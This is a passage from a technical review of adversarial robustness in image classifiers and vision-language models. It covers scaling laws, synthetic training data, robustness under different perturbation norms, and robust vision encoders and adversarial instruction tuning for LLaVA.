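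The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and number of images. For high-quality images, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52, so with 100 times the compute, the best model is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images. This is close to the equal scaling that researchers recommend for language models. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their ViT-H results.

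Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice by training new models. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the formulas, this network was too large for its training data. With the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6%. A smaller network also takes less compute to run after training, and according to the formula, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

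Their largest model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record. It still ranks first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. A method called MeanSparse, which modifies the same network after training, scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10% because an attack adapted to the method causes more misclassifications.

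### The predicted ceiling and the human comparison

The same formula predicts that scaling will eventually stop helping. With perfect training images, the fitted loss never falls below 0.48, and the best model trainable with $10^{25}$ operations would already reach 0.53. Bartoldson and colleagues convert these losses into accuracies and get a ceiling of about 90%.

They estimate that human-level accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. Their best model used just over $10^{21}$. Gaining the remaining 17 points would therefore take nearly nine tenfold increases in compute, each adding about two points on average.

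To find out why robust accuracy should have a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 adversarial test images that their best model misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each image without seeing the correct answer. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

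Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that many of the attacked images no longer match their labels. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the correct label. 727 images failed this test. Some were too ambiguous to recognise, while 39% showed a different class clearly enough to mislead most of the raters as well as the model. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

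The invalid images are a real problem for the benchmark, since a classifier shouldn't have to give an image its original label when it now looks like something else. The match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, for three reasons. First, the attack targeted the model, and an attack that targeted people directly could fool them more often. Second, people scored only about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the 2,629 images than on the attacked versions, so they got roughly one in nine wrong even without an attack. These errors account for about 3 of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%. Third, the estimate relies on three raters from the research team, which Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge is a very small sample.

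The fitted scaling law may also depend on the generated images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that synthetic training data helps most on the test images it most resembles. Training on a small fraction of the data, such as the 1% most similar to the test images, could give about the same robustness as training on all of it. If this applies to Bartoldson and colleagues' datasets, part of the benefit they attribute to more data may come from a better chance of generating images close to the test set. The law would then overestimate the improvement on new images that resemble neither the generated images nor the test set.

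### Whether these laws apply to ImageNet

Bartoldson and colleagues say their findings still need testing on other datasets and models, such as ViTs on ImageNet. AdvXL's eight runs can't provide that test. Even without image quality, the formula has five constants to fit for each source of data, while AdvXL has three runs on each version of ImageNet and one on each web dataset. The meaning of $D$ also differs. In the CIFAR-10 fits, almost every training image was new to the model, whereas AdvXL's models went through DataComp-1B four times and ImageNet-1k 200 times.

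The general pattern seems to carry over. If the data term dominates the loss, a larger model barely helps, as with ViT-H on ImageNet-1k. More data makes the extra parameters useful, as on ImageNet-21k.

AdvXL gained about 9 points of robust accuracy per tenfold increase in compute, far more than the average of two points per tenfold increase that the CIFAR-10 law predicts between the present record and its ceiling. The two projects reached similar amounts of compute, with AdvXL's ViT-g using a few times $10^{21}$ operations, including backward passes. But AdvXL classifies much larger images at half the perturbation radius, and its steepest improvement came from changing datasets, which the law would treat as a change in data quality. ImageNet models may also be at an earlier, steeper part of their curve.

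There is no good estimate of the ceiling on robust accuracy for ImageNet. A radius of 4/255 gives an attacker less room to change each pixel and so turn one object into another, which should make invalid images rarer. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small l2 perturbations, computed on robust networks, misled people on ImageNet photographs. Labels also limit accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers in *VanillaBench* have 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 91.0% on ImageNet, where many photographs contain several objects or belong to classes that are hard to tell apart. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore unlikely to exceed about 90%, even if no attack produces an invalid image.

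### Scaling without adversarial training

In another recent scaling law, model size appears to matter much more than data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 published vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the image changes, so a lower rate is better.

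In a fit on the amount of training data alone, each tenfold increase lowered the rate by 3.16 points. In a fit on model size alone, each tenfold increase lowered it by 13.4 points. But large models usually train on large datasets (the correlation here was 0.59), so each figure includes part of the other variable's effect. In a fit with both, the effect of model size was almost unchanged at 12.5 points, and the effect of data fell to 0.46 points.

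Neither fit applies to AdvXL, because Zimmerli and colleagues measured something other than robust accuracy under AutoAttack. All 36 models in the fits had ordinary training, which gives almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack however much data a model has seen. If the fits did apply, the first would predict a reduction of 9.5 points and the second 1.4, since DataComp-1B has about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet-1k.

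Zimmerli and colleagues also used different attacks. They changed colours at random, laid geometric patterns over the image, added objects, and used existing collections of drawings and of blurred or noisy photographs. None of these methods uses the model's gradients or limits how far a pixel can change. They measure how well a model handles unusual images, while AutoAttack searches for the worst small change to a normal one. Zimmerli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the same trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

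Even as a study of unusual images, the study can't fully separate the effect of data from other factors, because its 36 models differ in architecture, training method and data quality as well as in scale. DINOv2, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, slightly below that of models trained on about 155 times as many images. The sizes given for CLIP models also include the text encoder, which makes these models look less robust for their size than they are. CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, is listed at 428 million parameters, but its image encoder has only about 300 million.

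### The record in late 2026

As of October 2026, the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 appears to be 71.54%, which Wu and colleagues reached in 2025 with generated images. AdvXL's ViT-g still has the best result from web images, at 71.0%. The 0.54-point difference is 27 images out of 5,000, so it could be chance. No larger adversarial run on web images seems to have followed AdvXL for ImageNet classification.

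Research on smaller models has continued. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts from adversarial training on images generated by a diffusion model and adds the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal. On ImageNet, this raised a ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.3% to 56.4% and its clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3%. If robust accuracy rose with compute at AdvXL's average rate, the 2.1-point gain under AutoAttack would otherwise take about 1.7 times the compute.

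Public comparisons have been slower to include the large models. *VanillaBench* reports robust accuracies of about 26% to 64% for the ImageNet models on RobustBench's leaderboard, so AdvXL's results are not among them. For their 2026 study of human categorization, Reznik and colleagues generated images with Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, whose robust accuracies are more than ten points below the record.

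Leaving out the large models also makes robustness seem to require a larger loss of clean accuracy than it does. The leaderboard's ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% on clean images, and the highest clean accuracy on the leaderboard is 9.5 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g reach 83.9%, 7.1 points below that classifier.

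## Generated images as a substitute for web images

A diffusion model can generate extra training images to use in place of images from the web. It makes each image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, and it can produce as many images as the available compute allows. Each generated image needs a label. If the diffusion model takes a class as input, the label is the class requested. Otherwise, an ordinary classifier trained on the real images assigns one, as in Carmon and colleagues' work with unlabelled photographs. Adversarial training then uses the real and generated images together.

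### The CIFAR-10 precedent

Generated images were first used as a replacement for outside photographs. Robust CIFAR-10 models did much better with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of thumbnails, than with CIFAR-10 alone. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether generators trained only on the original training set could close this gap. With 100 million generated images, its largest network reached 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

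In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind AdvXL, switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept almost the same training pipeline as earlier work. EDM's images look no better than the older generator's, but they have a better FID (1.97, compared with 3.17). A network the same size as Gowal and colleagues' largest, trained for as many epochs on half as many generated images, reached 70.7% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 93.3%, up from 88.7%. The researchers report that their results also beat earlier records set with outside datasets.

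A generator trained on 50,000 images can help a classifier that already has the same 50,000, even though the generator has no other source of information. Adversarial training on a small dataset suffers from robust overfitting, in which the training loss keeps falling while robust accuracy on new images gets worse. Generated variations on the training images make memorization harder. Zekai Wang and colleagues found that overfitting eased with more than 500,000 generated images, and that longer training then helped.

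In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues measured how far generated images can replace real ones. They trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, drawing on 50 million EDM-generated images, and varied their share of the training mix.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
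| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Removing the last real images from the classifier's training data lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so including real images adds little once the generator has been trained on them.

### Larger networks or longer training

Wu, Song and colleagues also compared two sizes of vision transformer on the same 50 million images. The WideResNet in the table is by Zekai Wang and colleagues.

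| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

On the hardware used, a training step took about 3.25 times as long for ViT-L as for ViT-B. Training ViT-L for 2,000 epochs therefore took slightly more compute than training ViT-B for 6,000, and gave slightly lower robust accuracy. At this scale, longer training was at least as good a use of compute as a larger network. The 75.0% result combines a larger network with longer training, and no ViT-B was trained for 10,000 epochs to separate the two effects. In the l2 experiments, where both sizes trained for 6,000 epochs, ViT-L was only 0.2 points ahead.

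The 75.0% is also 1.3 points above the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, which used about six times as many distinct images of slightly better quality. But RobustBench's table does not include the ViT-L, so the figure depends on the researchers' own run of AutoAttack.

### Why ImageNet is harder

Fifty million images is 1,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Matching that ratio for ImageNet would take 1.28 billion images, about as many as DataComp-1B contains, and each would be much larger than a CIFAR-10 image. Generating an image could also take more compute than one round of adversarial training on it, because a diffusion model typically runs its network dozens of times or more per image.

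More generated images can also make a classifier worse. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) discusses an earlier project that fine-tuned a generator on ImageNet and used its output to train a ResNet-50, without adversarial attacks. Beyond 4.8 million generated images, about four times ImageNet's size, accuracy fell below that of a ResNet-50 trained on real images alone. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, which it says made the generator overfit to ImageNet and produce images that were too alike. This explanation was not tested directly because the earlier generator was never released. With the paper's own method, which deliberately varies foregrounds and backgrounds, accuracy kept improving as the number of generated images grew to six times ImageNet's size.

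The clearest ImageNet comparison for adversarial training is in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, by Huang, Chen and Lin. They generated four million images with LightningDiT, a diffusion transformer, and trained two networks with and without them for 100 epochs at 4/255. Each reported result is an average over three runs.

| Network | Clean, real images only | Clean, with generated images | AutoAttack, real images only | AutoAttack, with generated images |
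|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| ViT-B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 51.6% | 54.9% |

The gains of 4.9 and 3.3 points are well outside the variation between runs, but the baselines are weak. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B reached 55.8% without generated images, and Singh and colleagues' ViT-B reached 54.7%, both after longer training. Generated images therefore brought these networks roughly to the level other recipes had already reached. They also lowered the ViT-B's accuracy under an l2 attack by 2.5 points.

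### The 71.54% result

Wu, Huang and colleagues apparently hold the ImageNet record, at 71.54%, just ahead of AdvXL. Their paper has the same first author as the CIFAR-10 transformer work. In their abstract, they describe earlier gains from synthetic data as limited and attribute their own result to using more generated data and a larger model. They also observed that the loss oscillated during training, which they say led to adversarial overfitting, and they propose strategies to reduce it.

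The overfitting is somewhat surprising, since training on many generated images reduced it on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that ImageNet runs use far fewer generated images relative to the real dataset, and the networks are large enough to memorize many of them.

The abstract supports the claim that a model trained with generated images can match AdvXL, but it does not specify the generator, the number of images, the network, the training schedule, the starting weights or the strategies against oscillation, so it does not show how much each contributed. The 71.54% is nearly 17 points above the better of Huang, Chen and Lin's two models trained on real and generated images, and in their comparison four million generated images added at most five points. A larger network, a longer schedule, better starting weights or more images could each account for much of the remaining difference.

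### Whether web images are unnecessary

Generated images can largely replace web images on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model EDM was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set, and models trained on its images beat those trained with outside photographs. Because EDM used no outside data, RobustBench lists such models as using no extra data, with a note about the synthetic images.

On ImageNet, a model can depend on web data through its starting weights. Huang, Chen and Lin started from DINOv3, which Meta trained on well over a billion web images. Both sides of their comparison have the same starting weights, so it still shows what generated images add, but not how a model would do with no web data at all.

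Web data can also influence adversarial training through the image generator. REPA trains a diffusion model to match its internal representations to those of the image encoder DINOv2. The Decoder reported that this let one generator achieve in 400,000 training steps what had otherwise taken seven million. Even if such a generator is trained only on ImageNet photographs, it also carries information from DINOv2's much larger dataset. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion depend on web data more directly, because they learn from web images and captions.

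One experiment suggests that this outside information isn't always useful. Huang, Chen and Lin trained a classifier to match the internal features of a diffusion model, and compared two diffusion models for this purpose. On CIFAR-10 with one million generated images, matching EDM's features raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%. Matching Stable Diffusion 1.5's features raised it only to 63.6%, even though that model had a far larger training set. However, Stable Diffusion was at a disadvantage because it was designed for much larger images than CIFAR-10's.

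Web-trained encoders did even worse in this role. When Huang, Chen and Lin used DINOv3 or CLIP features as the target on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs, even with the weight of the matching term cut to a twelfth. MAE features failed in the same way. The researchers suspect that the diffusion model's features work because training on noisy images keeps them meaningful when an input changes slightly. DINOv3 weights can thus be a workable starting point for adversarial training even though the model's features are a poor target.

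An experiment to show that web images are unnecessary for adversarial training on ImageNet would need a generator trained only on ImageNet, without a web-trained encoder, and a classifier that starts from random or ImageNet-1k weights. A second run could replace the generated images with the same number of images from DataComp-1B. If the two models were equally robust, web images would have no advantage at that scale. The published results don't include this pair of runs.

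### Generated images that resemble test images

A generator that models the training distribution well and makes tens of millions of images will produce some that resemble each test image by chance, even if it has never seen the test set. *Rethinking RobustBench* calls this an implicit information advantage and argues that it inflates robustness scores. The study compared images by their features rather than pixel by pixel and found that synthetic datasets were more similar to the test set than the original training data was.

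Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set can work about as well as training on the full set. With 50 million generated images, that 1% would be 500,000, or 50 for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A small random sample seems to do less well. In Huang, Chen and Lin's comparison of published CIFAR-10 models, the same WideResNet reached 64.0% with one million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million, although the second model also trained three times as long.

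This is good evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't prove that the scores are misleading. A larger sample of real photographs would also contain closer matches to each test image, and training on it would be considered fair. Selecting the best 1% also requires access to the test images, which ordinary training does not use.

At least part of the effect may have a less troubling explanation, which is that realistic images help even without near matches to the test set. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million generated images by how easily a trained network could tell them apart from real CIFAR-10 images, divided them into ten equal groups, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real training images. Robust accuracy was up to four points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic. The ranking measured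 closeness to CIFAR-10 as a whole, not to particular test images. Images that are closer to the dataset as a whole are probably also closer to particular test images, though, so a new test set would be needed to separate the two effects. If generated data had inflated the scores, models trained on it would lose more accuracy on the new images than models trained without it.

It is unclear how far the concern extends to ImageNet. *Rethinking RobustBench* refers in its abstract to synthetic datasets orders of magnitude larger than the original training sets, which fits the CIFAR-10 models but not Huang, Chen and Lin's four million ImageNet images. Their set has only 80 generated images per validation image, and ImageNet photographs vary in far more ways than CIFAR-10's thumbnails, so close matches should be rarer. They would be more likely in a run with hundreds of millions of generated images.

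Web images could have the same advantage. DataComp-1B has about 26,000 images for every ImageNet validation image, and its filters favour ImageNet-like photographs. Removing near-duplicates would normally still leave different photographs of the same breed in the same pose. A test could group the validation images by their similarity to the nearest DataComp-1B image and compare AdvXL's lead over an ImageNet-only model in each group. If the lead were much smaller for images without close matches, similarity would explain part of AdvXL's record too.

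## Robustness to other attacks and in vision-language models

AdvXL's ViT-g reached its record 71.0% robust accuracy against l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, the kind of attack it had trained on. Real attackers need not stay within that limit, and real images also vary without any attack. If scaling up the model, data and compute improves robustness only to the training attack, the result is much less useful than it seems.

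### Attacks in other norms

Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with l2 perturbations of radius 2 and l1 perturbations of radius 75. All the models in the table were trained only against l-infinity attacks.

| Model | Test image size | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 224 | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| Swin-B | 224 | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 224 | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
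| ConvNeXt-L, conv. stem | 224 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, conv. stem | 336 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 336 (presumably) | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 336 (presumably) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The ConvNeXt-L tested at 336 pixels had the best earlier l2 and l1 results. The ViT-g beats it by 11.6 points in l-infinity, 14.2 in l2 and 12.9 in l1. The gains are larger for l2 and l1, the two attacks not used in training, which is good evidence that AdvXL's robustness is not limited to the type of perturbation used in training.

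The ViT-g is still weak against l1 attacks. Its l1 accuracy is 24 points below its l-infinity accuracy, a gap only slightly smaller than the ConvNeXt-L's 26 points. If an attacker could choose any of the three norms for each image, the ViT-g's accuracy would be at most 46.7%.

A model that is more robust in l-infinity can be less robust in other norms. At 224 pixels, with a convolutional stem in both models, ConvNeXt-L is 1.4 points ahead of the smaller ConvNeXt-B in l-infinity, but 2.4 points behind in l2 and 1.4 behind in l1. This may be because ConvNeXt-L had shorter training, on 128 million samples compared with 320 million for ConvNeXt-B.

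### Why robustness in one norm partly carries over

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss rises by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. The largest rise an attacker can cause depends on the norm:

$$\frac{4}{255}\sum_i|g_i|\ \ (\text{l-infinity}),\qquad 2\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\ \ (\text{l2}),\qquad 75\,\max_i|g_i|\ \ (\text{l1})$$

An l-infinity attacker changes every value by the full amount. An l2 attacker changes each value in proportion to its gradient, and an l1 attacker spends everything on the values with the largest gradients. (The l1 formula ignores the rule that a colour value must stay between 0 and 1, which forces the attacker to use at least 75 values.)

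Suppose that all 150,528 colour values of a 224-pixel image have a gradient of size 1. The l-infinity attack then raises the loss by about 2,361, the l2 attack by about 776 and the l1 attack by about 75, so a model that withstands the l-infinity attack will also withstand the other two. If instead 1% of the values have a gradient of size 100 and the rest have a gradient of zero, the l-infinity attack still raises the loss by about 2,361, but the l2 attack raises it by about 7,760 and the l1 attack by about 7,500.

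Training against l-infinity attacks reduces the sum of the gradient's magnitudes across input values, which also limits the damage from attacks in other norms. It does little to stop the remaining gradient from concentrating on a few input values. Under a linear approximation, the l2 attack becomes stronger than the l-infinity attack when the gradient is concentrated on less than about 11% of the input values, and the l1 attack does so below about 3%. Every model in the table does worst under the l1 attack, which suggests that their gradients have some very large entries. Real loss surfaces are curved, so this calculation explains the direction of the effect but cannot predict the accuracies.

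### The effect of image size and the convolutional stem

Testing the ConvNeXt-L on larger images raised its l-infinity accuracy by only 1.7 points but its l2 accuracy by 9.2 and its l1 accuracy by 11.6.

Much of the l2 and l1 gain probably comes from keeping the radius fixed as resolution increases, which makes the attack weaker relative to the image. A 336-pixel image has 2.25 times as many colour values as a 224-pixel one. Enlarging a perturbation along with the image leaves its l-infinity norm unchanged but multiplies its l2 norm by 1.5 and its l1 norm by 2.25. An l2 radius of 2 at 336 pixels is therefore roughly equivalent to a radius of 1.33 at 224 pixels, and an l1 radius of 75 to one of 33.

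For this reason, l2 and l1 scores are comparable only at the same image size. Provided that AdvXL's models were tested at 336 pixels, the fair estimates of the ViT-g's lead are 14.2 points in l2 and 12.9 in l1. Its leads over the best models tested at 224 pixels are larger, at 21.0 and 22.8 points, but those comparisons mix image sizes.

The convolutional stem seems to help too. The ConvNeXt-B with a stem is 0.5 points ahead of the one without it in l-infinity, 4.7 points ahead in l2 and 2.4 in l1. The two come from different groups, and only the one with the stem started from pretrained weights, so the stem may not account for the whole difference. AdvXL's vision transformers have no such stem and still do much better.

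### Larger radii and natural distribution shifts

Another kind of unseen attack uses the same norm as training but a larger radius. Robustness declines quickly as the radius grows, as it did for Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B between 4/255 and 8/255. Wang and colleagues tested their classifiers at only one radius in each norm. The tests of AdvXL's encoders at 8/255 used vision-language models, covered below.

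Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse on images that differ naturally from its training set. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on seven shifted versions of ImageNet. These are their results for ConvNeXt-L, without any attack.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| ObjectNet (backgrounds, rotations, viewpoints) | 27.1% | 17.7% |
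| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 41.3% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather) | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.1% | 45.1% |

The ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the model's error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Higher is better, but the score is not an accuracy.

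Adversarial training lowered the score on four of the seven shifted test sets by more than the 6.2 points lost on ordinary validation images. It raised the score on the other three, which change an object's texture or colour but keep its outline. ViT-S followed the same pattern, with larger gains. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 30.4% to 46.0%, enough to raise its average across the benchmark's ten test sets from 34.0% to 35.2%.

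Liu and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on shape. They filtered fine detail out of images and measured how much detail each network needed to give the correct answer. Adversarially trained networks needed less. Shape is a good cue for a sketch of a dog, but it can mislead when a photograph shows the dog from an odd angle, and weather effects such as fog can hide the outline.

These networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The closest test at web scale is of ΔCLIP, a model from Wang, Xie and colleagues. It scores 91.3% on clean images from ImageNet-R and 68.3% on those from ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 87.8% and 59.6% for OpenAI's ordinary CLIP ViT-L, but it scores lower than CLIP on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The pattern is similar to the one in Liu and colleagues' results, with the best results on drawings and the worst on hard photographs.

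Training data could explain part of this pattern. Training on OpenAI's private dataset is known to help on ImageNet-A, and an ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 46.5% on that benchmark, close to ΔCLIP's 46.1%, and 3.4 points below ΔCLIP on ObjectNet. Web-scale adversarial training therefore seems compatible with normal accuracy on distribution-shifted photographs, but measuring how much it reduces accuracy would require a comparison with an ordinary ViT-H trained on the same captions.

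ΔCLIP also keeps much of its robustness on distribution-shifted images. Under attack at 4/255, it correctly classifies 81.5% of the ImageNet-R images and 57.4% of the sketches, compared with 41.9% and 34.3% for TeCoA.

### Robust encoders in a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text. LLaVA, a widely studied example, has a vision encoder, a language model and a small projection layer that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. An attacker can change the pixels so that the language model gives a wrong answer. The encoder is normally CLIP's, which has almost no robustness, so an obvious defence is to replace it with a robust one.

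In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) compared vision encoders in LLaVA, using a seven-billion-parameter language model. LLaVA is trained in two stages, with the vision encoder frozen in both. The first stage trains the projection layer on image-text pairs, and the second trains the projection layer and the language model to follow instructions.

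The comparison includes two robust versions of CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP. Both had short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255, using similar methods that keep the image vectors close to the original ones. It also includes a ViT-B trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g, and the encoders AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which had adversarial pre-training on web captions but no final training on ImageNet.

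Malik, Naseer and Khan tested captioning on two datasets and question answering on four, with 500 images from each. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100, and answers by accuracy. The strongest attack, at a radius of 8/255, first perturbs each image to move the output away from each of several correct captions or answers, then repeats this at higher numerical precision on the images where the first stage failed. The table gives averages over the datasets.

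| Encoder | Size | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-L | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | ViT-L | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | ViT-L | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet-only | ViT-B | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL | ViT-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL | ViT-g | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
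| AdvXLCLIP-L | ViT-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXL's robustness carries over to a different task, captioning, and to twice its training radius. With the ViT-g, AdvXL's captioning score under attack is more than two and a half times FARE's. A weaker attack would have hidden much of this difference, because FARE scores 39.0 on captions under a single run of APGD at 8/255, three times its score under the stronger attack.

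The ImageNet-trained AdvXL encoders lose a lot of clean performance, slightly more than FARE does. The loss is greatest on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Accuracy there is 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL's ViT-g. AdvXLCLIP-L reaches 39.0%. The last stages of AdvXL's training train the encoder only to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, so it may well lose its ability to represent text.

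Adding the ordinary CLIP encoder alongside AdvXL's does not solve this problem, because an attacker can target the weaker encoder. In a separate set of runs, the combination of CLIP and AdvXL's ViT-g matched CLIP's clean performance but was also vulnerable to attack, as CLIP is. Averaged over two captioning datasets and TextVQA, the score under attack at 8/255 was 43.5 with the ViT-g alone and 8.0 with both encoders.

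### Encoder size or adversarial pre-training

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28.5 points on captioning and 11.7 points on question answering when the images are attacked, and it also does better on clean images. Model size cannot explain the advantage, because AdvXLCLIP-L, FARE and CLIP all use a ViT-L.

Increasing the encoder's size adds much less. AdvXLCLIP-H has roughly twice as many parameters as AdvXLCLIP-L, but its average captioning score under attack is only 2.7 points higher, at 44.2. Its captioning score on clean images is 100.0, practically equal to CLIP's. Moving from AdvXL's ViT-H to its ViT-g adds 1.5 points on captioning under attack and 1.1 on question answering.

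The advantage therefore comes mostly from how the encoders were trained, which differed in several ways. AdvXLCLIP-L saw far more images than FARE, was trained adversarially on web captions, and did not have to stay close to CLIP's original vectors. Malik, Naseer and Khan emphasise the last difference and argue that this constraint limits how robust FARE and Sim-CLIP can become. But the constraint also lets a FARE encoder replace CLIP in a finished LLaVA, while an AdvXL encoder requires retraining the projection layer and language model.

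They also conclude that the captions matter more than scale, because the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet did so badly. The comparison is too uneven to support this, because the ViT-B is much smaller than the other encoders and was trained on about a thousandth as many distinct images. AdvXL's ViT-H with ImageNet-21k as its first-stage data would be a better test, because it also learned from class labels, but at a larger scale.

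The evidence is better that the final training on ImageNet does harm. AdvXLCLIP-L is smaller than both AdvXL encoders but does better than them on every average in the table. The comparison isn't exact, because these encoders may have differed before the ImageNet stage. If AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H are the released ΔCLIP models, which come in the same two sizes, they also trained on synthetic captions and finished at a radius of 8/255.

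### Adversarial instruction tuning

The language model can also take part in the defence. In adversarial instruction tuning, the attack changes the image $x$ to make the correct answer $y$ less likely, and the model learns to give that answer anyway:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_t\log p_\phi\big(y_t\mid x+\delta,\ q,\ y_{<t}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's next word or part of a word, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\phi$ contains the weights being trained.

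In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues first gave LLaVA the ΔCLIP encoder and trained it normally, calling the result ΔLLaVA. They then trained two versions with adversarial instruction tuning, one with three attack steps at 4/255 and the other with five steps at 8/255.

| Model | Captions (COCO), clean | Captions, 8/255 | Answers (VQAv2), clean | Answers, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
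| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Tuning at 4/255 adds about three points under attack and lowers clean scores by 3.5 points on captioning and one point on question answering. Tuning at 8/255 adds 11.3 points on question answering under attack but lowers the clean captioning score by 11.5 points. On Flickr30k, a second captioning dataset, it lowers the clean score by 14.0 points and raises the score under attack by only 0.4.

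The benefit was similar with AdvXLCLIP-L. Malik, Naseer and Khan tuned at 4/255 with three attack steps. Under attack, this raised the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. The clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points, respectively. Extending adversarial training to the projection layer's first stage made little difference.

Both groups found that the method fails with an ordinary CLIP encoder. In Malik, Naseer and Khan's experiments, it lowered the captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave the model no robustness. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe their attempt as a complete crash. With a frozen CLIP encoder, an attacker can move the image vectors almost anywhere, so the language model may do best to rely less on the image.

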